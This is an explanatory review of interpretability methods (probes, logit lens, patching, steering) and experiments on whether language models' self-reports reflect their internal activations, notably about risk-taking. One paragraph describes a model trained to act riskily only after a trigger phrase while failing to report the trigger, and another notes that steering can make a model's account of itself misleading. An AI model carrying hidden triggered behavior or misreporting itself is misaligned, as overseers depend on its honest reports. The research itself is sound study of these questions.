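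## Looking inside the network with probes and steering

A model that correctly predicts the second letter of its reply may or may not have worked out the reply first. Its activations might show which, but the prediction alone doesn't. Anyone with the model's weights can record what each layer computes, change those activations partway through, and see whether the prediction changes too.

### Four ways to look inside

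Researchers train a *probe* to predict a label from a model's activations. They record the activations h at one layer for many inputs, then fit weights w and a constant b:

P(label) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·h + b)))

Suppose researchers want to know whether a model's activations show in advance that it will give in to a user who disagrees. They could record the activations just before each of a thousand replies and train a probe on half of them to predict whether the model gives in. If the probe then predicts the other half well, the activations contain information about what the model will do.

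The *logit lens* needs no training. To produce its output, a language model multiplies its final activations by a large table of numbers, the unembedding matrix W, which gives a score for every token. With the logit lens, researchers apply this last step to an earlier layer ℓ:

scores at layer ℓ = W · norm(h at layer ℓ)

Here "norm" is the rescaling the model applies before its output. The scores show which tokens would be most likely if the model stopped at that layer. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of these methods, gives the example of a twelve-layer model processing "A B C A B". The token C might enter the top 20 at layer 6 and reach first place at the last layer. The method can miss information because middle layers may store it in a format that the last step can't decode.

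In *activation patching*, researchers change some of a model's activations during a run to see whether its output depends on them. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with the prompts "Paris is the capital of" and "Rome is the capital of". Researchers run the model on both prompts, then run it on the Paris prompt again, replacing the activations for "Paris" at one layer with those for "Rome". If the model now answers "Italy", its answer depends on the activations at that layer and position.

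*Steering* adds a direction v to the activations with some strength α:

h′ = h + αv

If adding a vector v to a model's activations makes it gamble more, activations along v can influence its choices. That doesn't show that the model normally uses v to choose, since adding a large multiple of v can put the network in a state it would never reach by itself.

Probes and the logit lens can find information that the model doesn't use. *PatchLens* (2026) points out that later layers may overwrite a word that the logit lens ranks first at layer 10, and that information those layers use may never appear among the top words. A probe can also infer the label from other information. If a model gives in more often on law questions, a probe can use activations that represent the question's subject to predict whether the model will give in, even if nothing in them represents the coming reply.

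Patching provides evidence about what a network uses, but its results are easy to overgeneralize. If replacing one component's output changes the answer's score by 0.5, the change may be different when an earlier component behaves differently. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, show that patching one place at a time generally can't determine whether it would be. In 171 of 185 runs on three models, the interaction they predicted between two places was more than ten times as visible, in mean square, when they patched both together. In one well-studied circuit, however, changing the earlier component altered the later one's effect by a median of only 2.6 percent of its typical size.

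### Replacing "Fuji" with "Everest"

Researchers could use these methods to test the two-step account of self-simulation directly. On that account, a model asked for the second letter of the word it would write after "Near the summits of Mount" first represents "Fuji" and then extracts the "u".

The test would go like this:

1. Choose an open model that normally continues the sentence with "Fuji" and correctly predicts "u".
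2. Ask for the second letter only, and look for "Fuji" in the middle layers with a probe or the logit lens.
3. Record the corresponding activations for a sentence that the model would complete with "Everest", such as one about climbers in Nepal.
4. Ask about the original sentence again, replace the "Fuji" activations with the "Everest" ones, and see whether the answer moves from "u" to "v".

The size of the effect is

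shift = log[P(v)/P(u)] after the replacement − log[P(v)/P(u)] before it

If the probabilities of "u" and "v" go from 80 and 2 percent to 10 and 60 percent, the shift is about 5.5.

Finding "Fuji" in step 2 would not be enough. A language model is trained to predict the next word at every position in a text, so "Fuji" may be present at the word "Mount" whatever the question is. Researchers could check by asking the model how many words the sentence has instead. If "Fuji" is just as easy to find then, its presence is little evidence of how the model answers the question about the letter.

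The replacement in step 4 needs controls too. If the "Everest" activations come from a run in which the model was also working out the second letter, they may already contain "v", and the patch would just copy the answer across. A better source is a run in which the model answers a question about something else, such as the length of its reply. Another useful control is "Rushmore", which also has "u" as its second letter.

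| Replacement for "Fuji" | Property asked for | If the model reads the property off the word | If it uses a fact such as "my second letter is usually a vowel" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everest | Second letter | "u" changes to "v" | Stays "u" |
| Rushmore | Second letter | Stays "u" | Stays "u" |
| Everest | Number of letters | 4 changes to 7 | Stays the same |

If the model relies on an abstract self-model, the replacement usually shouldn't change the result, because a general fact about its answers doesn't depend on the word "Fuji". But if the model has stored "I say Fuji when a sentence is about mountains", it could retrieve that fact, get "Fuji" from it and then find the second letter, so the replacement would change this answer to "v" as well. A generic model could also supply "Fuji", as the word most writers would choose.

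To find out where the word came from, researchers could finetune the model on ordinary text until it continues the sentence with "Everest", without training it on any questions about itself. If the model simulates its reply, "Everest" should appear in the middle layers when they ask for the letter, whereas "Fuji" should still appear there if it relies on an old stored fact. They could also look for components that determine the ordinary continuation and check whether patching them changes the predicted letter.

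A failed replacement would be harder to interpret. The network may hold several copies of "Fuji" that researchers would have to replace together. They might also make the replacement too late, after the network has worked out the letter or when it has too few layers left to spell a new word. In *Detecting the Disturbance* (2025), a model had to locate a signal that researchers had added to its activations at layer 2. Using the logit lens, they could read the correct answer from the activations 28 percent of the time at layer 4, which is near chance, 60 percent at layer 12 and 72 percent at layer 20. So the model needed many layers to turn the signal into an answer.

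As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published this test. Binder and colleagues left the mechanism for future work and suggested studying it in open models such as Llama 70B. Naphade and colleagues had a model predict its own choice in one run and answer directly in another. They copied an attention pattern from the first run into the second, but they didn't replace a representation of the predicted reply.

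The closest experiment may be one in *From Simulation to Enaction*. A model answered an open-ended request, then reported whether someone else had written the beginning of its answer. The researchers left the text unchanged but replaced the stored activations for the user's request with ones from a more specific request. In all eight subject areas they tried, they could get the model to deny writing an answer it had written freely, at least if they made the replacement at the right moment.

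They suggest that the model stores its intended topic alongside the user's words and later compares its answer with that topic. If so, activations about a coming reply can affect a model's reports about itself. However, the new activations also carried a different request, so the model may have detected a mismatch between its answer and the apparent request without using any record of its own intention. It also made its report after writing the answer, whereas the "Fuji" test requires it to predict one.

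Li and colleagues trained models to predict the results of patching and to describe what individual directions in the activations of Llama-3.1-8B represent. Llama-3.1-8B generally explained itself better than unrelated models explained it. But on a 100-point scale for matching reference descriptions, it scored 76.2, while two close relatives scored 77.0 and 77.1. The larger Llama-3.1-70B scored 63.9, which rose to 74.1 when the researchers first trained a conversion between the two models' activations. Much of the advantage therefore seems to come from using the same format for activations, which close relatives also use.

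### What a classifier can learn from the input alone

A model that seems to report its own activations may instead be reporting something about the text. Singh and colleagues found this when they re-examined an experiment by Li Ji-An and colleagues, who gave models short first-person descriptions of actions, such as a parent telling a crying baby that she is loved, or that she is hated. The experimenters labeled each sentence "high" or "low" based on where the model's activations for it fell along some direction. They then put labeled examples in the model's prompt and had it label new sentences. It did much better than chance, as if it could detect where its own activations fell.

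In one version, the direction came from a probe trained to detect unethical actions. A model could therefore get the labels right by judging the actions, without reading its own activations. Singh and colleagues randomly shuffled the ethical labels before training the probe. The probe still produced a definite direction. A model that could read its own activations might have reported where they fell along that direction, but accuracy dropped almost to what a model would get by always giving the more common label.

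In another version, the researchers used the direction along which the activations varied most. They trained probes on the input embeddings, the fixed lists of numbers that represent each token before the first layer processes it, so the probes had no access to later computation. They also averaged the embeddings over the sentence, which removed the word order. With the same number of examples, the probes matched or beat the models' apparent reports about themselves.

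Singh and colleagues found the same problem in an experiment on conflicts between what a model knows and what its prompt claims, such as a prompt that makes Rome the capital of France. The model had to rate how strongly its activations favored each answer, using three categories. Across two models and two measures, probes given only the embeddings of "France" and "Rome" were right 50 to 57 percent of the time, while the models were right 42 to 54 percent of the time. The names alone therefore contain enough information to do about as well as the models did. The probes' higher scores don't show that they were better, because they had more examples to learn from.

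These controls don't prove that the models used only the input. A model might have access to states that affect its behavior but not to an arbitrary direction that has no effect on it. Still, if a classifier that never sees the model's later activations does just as well, researchers can't count such reports as evidence of privileged access.

The same applies to probes for self-simulation. Suppose a probe on the middle layers predicts a model's replies with 85 percent accuracy while the model is answering questions about them. That result is less impressive if a probe on the input embeddings reaches 80 percent. Much of the answer may be available from the text, since a prompt like "Near the summits of Mount" has few likely continuations.

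One solution is to keep the text the same and change the model. Researchers could finetune two copies to continue the sentence differently, one with "Fuji" and the other with "Everest", while leaving their embeddings unchanged. No classifier given only the input could tell which copy would produce which word. Another solution is to train the same kind of probe on a different model's activations and use it to predict the first model's replies. This would be a version of cross-prediction, and a harder test than averaged embeddings, because the other model has also processed the sentence.

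Steering tests need such controls too. In Lindsey's experiments, Claude models could sometimes detect that a researcher had added a concept to their activations. Singh and colleagues repeated the test on open models and added trials that used only the prompt, telling the model it was obsessed with a concept such as the sea. In these trials, Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B often reported that their activations had been tampered with. Even when they could choose between tampering, a manipulative prompt and neither, the models couldn't reliably tell the first two apart, so they may have detected only that something was odd.

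### One direction for a habit and its description

Betley and colleagues found that models finetuned on gambles describe themselves as risk-seeking. Steering can help show whether the gambling habit and the self-description depend on the same activations. In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Atticus Wang and colleagues studied what such training changed inside Google's Gemma 3 12B. An earlier account of the work, *Interim Research Report: Mechanisms of Awareness*, gives an example training question in which the model chooses between a meme that will certainly get 100 likes and one that will get either 1,000 or none.

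Wang and colleagues finetuned a single layer and compared what the training added to its output on different texts. To compare two directions, they used the cosine similarity:

cos(v, w) = v·w / (|v||w|)

Cosine similarity is 1 when two directions are the same, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. The additions were along almost the same line whether the model was reading a training question or a passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. When the researchers applied the logit lens to the direction from a safety-trained model, the top ten tokens included "cautious", "lowering", "clarinet" and words for "reduce" in other languages.

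They then trained a steering vector from scratch on the choices alone. Adding this vector changed the model's descriptions of its own attitude to risk at least as well as finetuning did. The researchers suggest that the model already uses a general representation of risk in many tasks, and that training on choices influences that representation.

The interim report also found that steering affected the model's answers at roughly the same layers whether the questions asked about its risk attitude or asked it to choose. Removing "you" from the questions made little difference. This suggests that the model was applying a general push toward caution or risk, with no special step for thinking about itself. The researchers agreed with a reader, though, that the result wasn't conclusive, partly because the questions about attitude were so similar to the choices.

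Bozoukov and colleagues extended the steering experiments to insecure code and the secret-word game. Their trained additions, called rank-one updates, were each limited to a single direction. When the researchers replaced each update with a single trained steering vector, the share of answers that showed awareness of the habit was 100 percent for risk, 87 percent for insecure code, and 66 and 61 percent for the two secret words. These shares were about the same as with the updates.

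They also compared the directions for risk and insecure code within one model. Most pairs had a cosine similarity near zero, and the largest in magnitude was −0.27. Removing the insecure-code directions from the risk vectors barely affected the model's answers about risk, which still showed awareness at least 92 percent of the time. Each vector therefore seems to push the model toward one habit, and the model's description of itself changes with that habit. Steering doesn't seem to switch on a general ability to know oneself.

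This fits the idea that the model's self-report is read from the habit itself better than the idea that it comes from a separately stored fact, but steering vectors don't always change both the behavior and the self-report. When Wang and colleagues trained a model to take risks only after a trigger phrase, one constant vector was enough to produce the conditional behavior, apparently because it changed how the model attended to the trigger. The model followed the trigger almost perfectly but didn't correctly report having one.

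### When self-report and behavior need different directions

Kocielnik, Song and colleagues tested a harder case in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (October 2026). They examined whether one direction still affects both self-report and behavior when the two share little wording. Earlier studies had found gaps between questionnaires and behavior by changing prompts, so the gaps might have arisen because the two kinds of prompt put the model in different states. The researchers instead added the same direction, at the same relative strength, while a model filled in a questionnaire and, separately, while it did a task.

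The researchers gave two tasks and two questionnaires to four open models with 7 or 8 billion weights: Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, OLMo-3-7B and Ministral-3-8B. In one task, the model chose how many of 32 cards to turn over. Each card could win points, but a loss card would end the round with a penalty. In the other, the model chose how many times to pump a balloon that might burst. One questionnaire asked how likely the model was to do each of 30 risky things. The other was a Big Five personality test, which never mentions risk. The researchers scored it by how closely the model's answers matched the profile of human risk-takers.

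They built the directions in nine ways, each from a contrast between more and less risk. Some came from instructions for a task, such as "Flip as many cards as possible". Others came from the model's own decisions, comparing its activations on card games where it tended to turn over many cards with its activations on games where it turned over few. The rest came from descriptions of people, such as someone who seeks thrills or is outgoing and imaginative.

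For each direction, the researchers compared the model's answers when they added it and when they subtracted it:

swing = score with +αv − score with −αv

They divided this by the standard deviation of the swings from random directions. A direction counted as having an effect if its swing differed from the random average in the expected way by more than 3.5 standard deviations. Each "cell" in the results is one way of building a direction, tested on one model with one task or questionnaire.

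| Source of the direction | Cells with an effect on behavior | Median effect on behavior | Cells with an effect on self-report | Median effect on self-report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trait descriptions | 0 of 40 | 0.7 for risk traits, 0.4 for Big Five | 31 of 40 | 6.6 for risk traits, 8.9 for Big Five |
| The model's own choices | 16 of 16 | 42.1 | Weak and inconsistent | 1.8 |
| Task instructions | 11 of 16 | 6.2 | 24 of 32 | 33.4 on risky activities, 6.9 on personality |

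Steering directions derived from trait descriptions made the models describe themselves as bolder without making them take more risks. Directions derived from the models' own choices did roughly the reverse. Steering at eight times the usual strength didn't make either kind of direction reliably affect both self-descriptions and risk-taking.

Task instructions seemed to be the exception. But an instruction to flip as many cards as possible also contains the idea of a large number, which could raise the answer to "How many cards?" without affecting the model's attitude to risk. Kocielnik and colleagues therefore built twelve directions for superficial features, including quantities, task wording, response format and agreement with the questionnaire items. They removed each from the steering vectors by subtracting the part that lay along it. For a feature direction q of length 1, this gives

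v′ = v − (v·q)q

Only 32 percent of the task instructions' effect on behavior remained, too little to count as an effect at any strength tested. The directions from the models' own choices kept 74 percent of theirs. About 65 percent of the effect on self-report remained for every source that had one. The correction may go too far for the instructions, since taking a risk in these tasks also means choosing a large number. Either way, the instructions don't provide good evidence of a general attitude to risk behind both the reports and the behavior.

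The directions that changed behavior were also nearly orthogonal (at right angles) to those that changed self-report. A push along one therefore leaves the position along the other almost unchanged, just as moving due north doesn't take you east. When the researchers removed everything a behavior direction shared with the self-report directions, it kept 92 to 97 percent of its effect. The task instructions also kept their full effect on self-report after the reverse operation.

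Near-orthogonality alone doesn't show that self-report and behavior have separate causes. In a space with 4,096 dimensions, the size of Llama-3.1-8B's activations, even two random directions typically have a cosine similarity of only about 0.01 in magnitude. Two directions can also be almost orthogonal and still affect the same thing. Kocielnik and colleagues found that the directions from task instructions and from the models' own choices both affected behavior, and kept 92 percent of their effects after the researchers removed what they had in common. The selective effects in the table are stronger evidence of separate causes.

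Directions that start out separate can also depend on the same later computation. The effects shrank much more when the researchers removed other directions with the same kind of effect from the model's activations throughout the network than when they removed them only from the steering vector. The directions from the models' own choices kept only 40 percent of their effect on behavior. Such broad removal can disrupt a model's ability to answer at all, so it's unclear how much of the loss is specific to risk. By combining directions, the researchers could shift self-report and behavior the same way or opposite ways, so a steered model's account of itself can be misleading.

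Unlike in these results, the vector that Wang and colleagues trained only on choices also changed self-descriptions. This may be partly because the choices were different. The options in the meme example differ in risk, and a question about risk attitude involves the same idea. The directions from card games seem to have been much narrower, as they kept only 7 percent of their effect on behavior on the other task. Wang and colleagues also trained their vector to produce the desired choices, while Kocielnik and colleagues found directions in decisions the models already made. Kocielnik and colleagues suggest that training on risky choices may strengthen a link between behavior and self-report that is weak beforehand.

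Risk-taking may also be an unusually difficult trait to study this way. People's answers to different risk questionnaires tend to agree, but their behavior on a risk task correlates only weakly with those answers or with their behavior on other risk tasks. The gap between models' self-reports and behavior could therefore come partly from tasks that don't measure a general willingness to take risks. The balloon task is also weak evidence because the models put only about 4 percent of their probability on the answers that the researchers scored. The study tested one trait in four fairly small models, using single decisions. It shows that self-report and behavior can diverge inside a network, but not how often this happens with other traits or in the larger models that most people use.

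We would expect these results if the models answered the questionnaires from an abstract self-model or a generic model of bold people. They are weaker evidence against self-simulation, because a model that simulated itself skydiving would have no reason to change its answer when pushed toward turning over more cards. A fairer test would add the same push and ask the model whether it would turn over more than half the cards if it played the game. Kocielnik and colleagues didn't ask the models to predict their own choices in the tasks.
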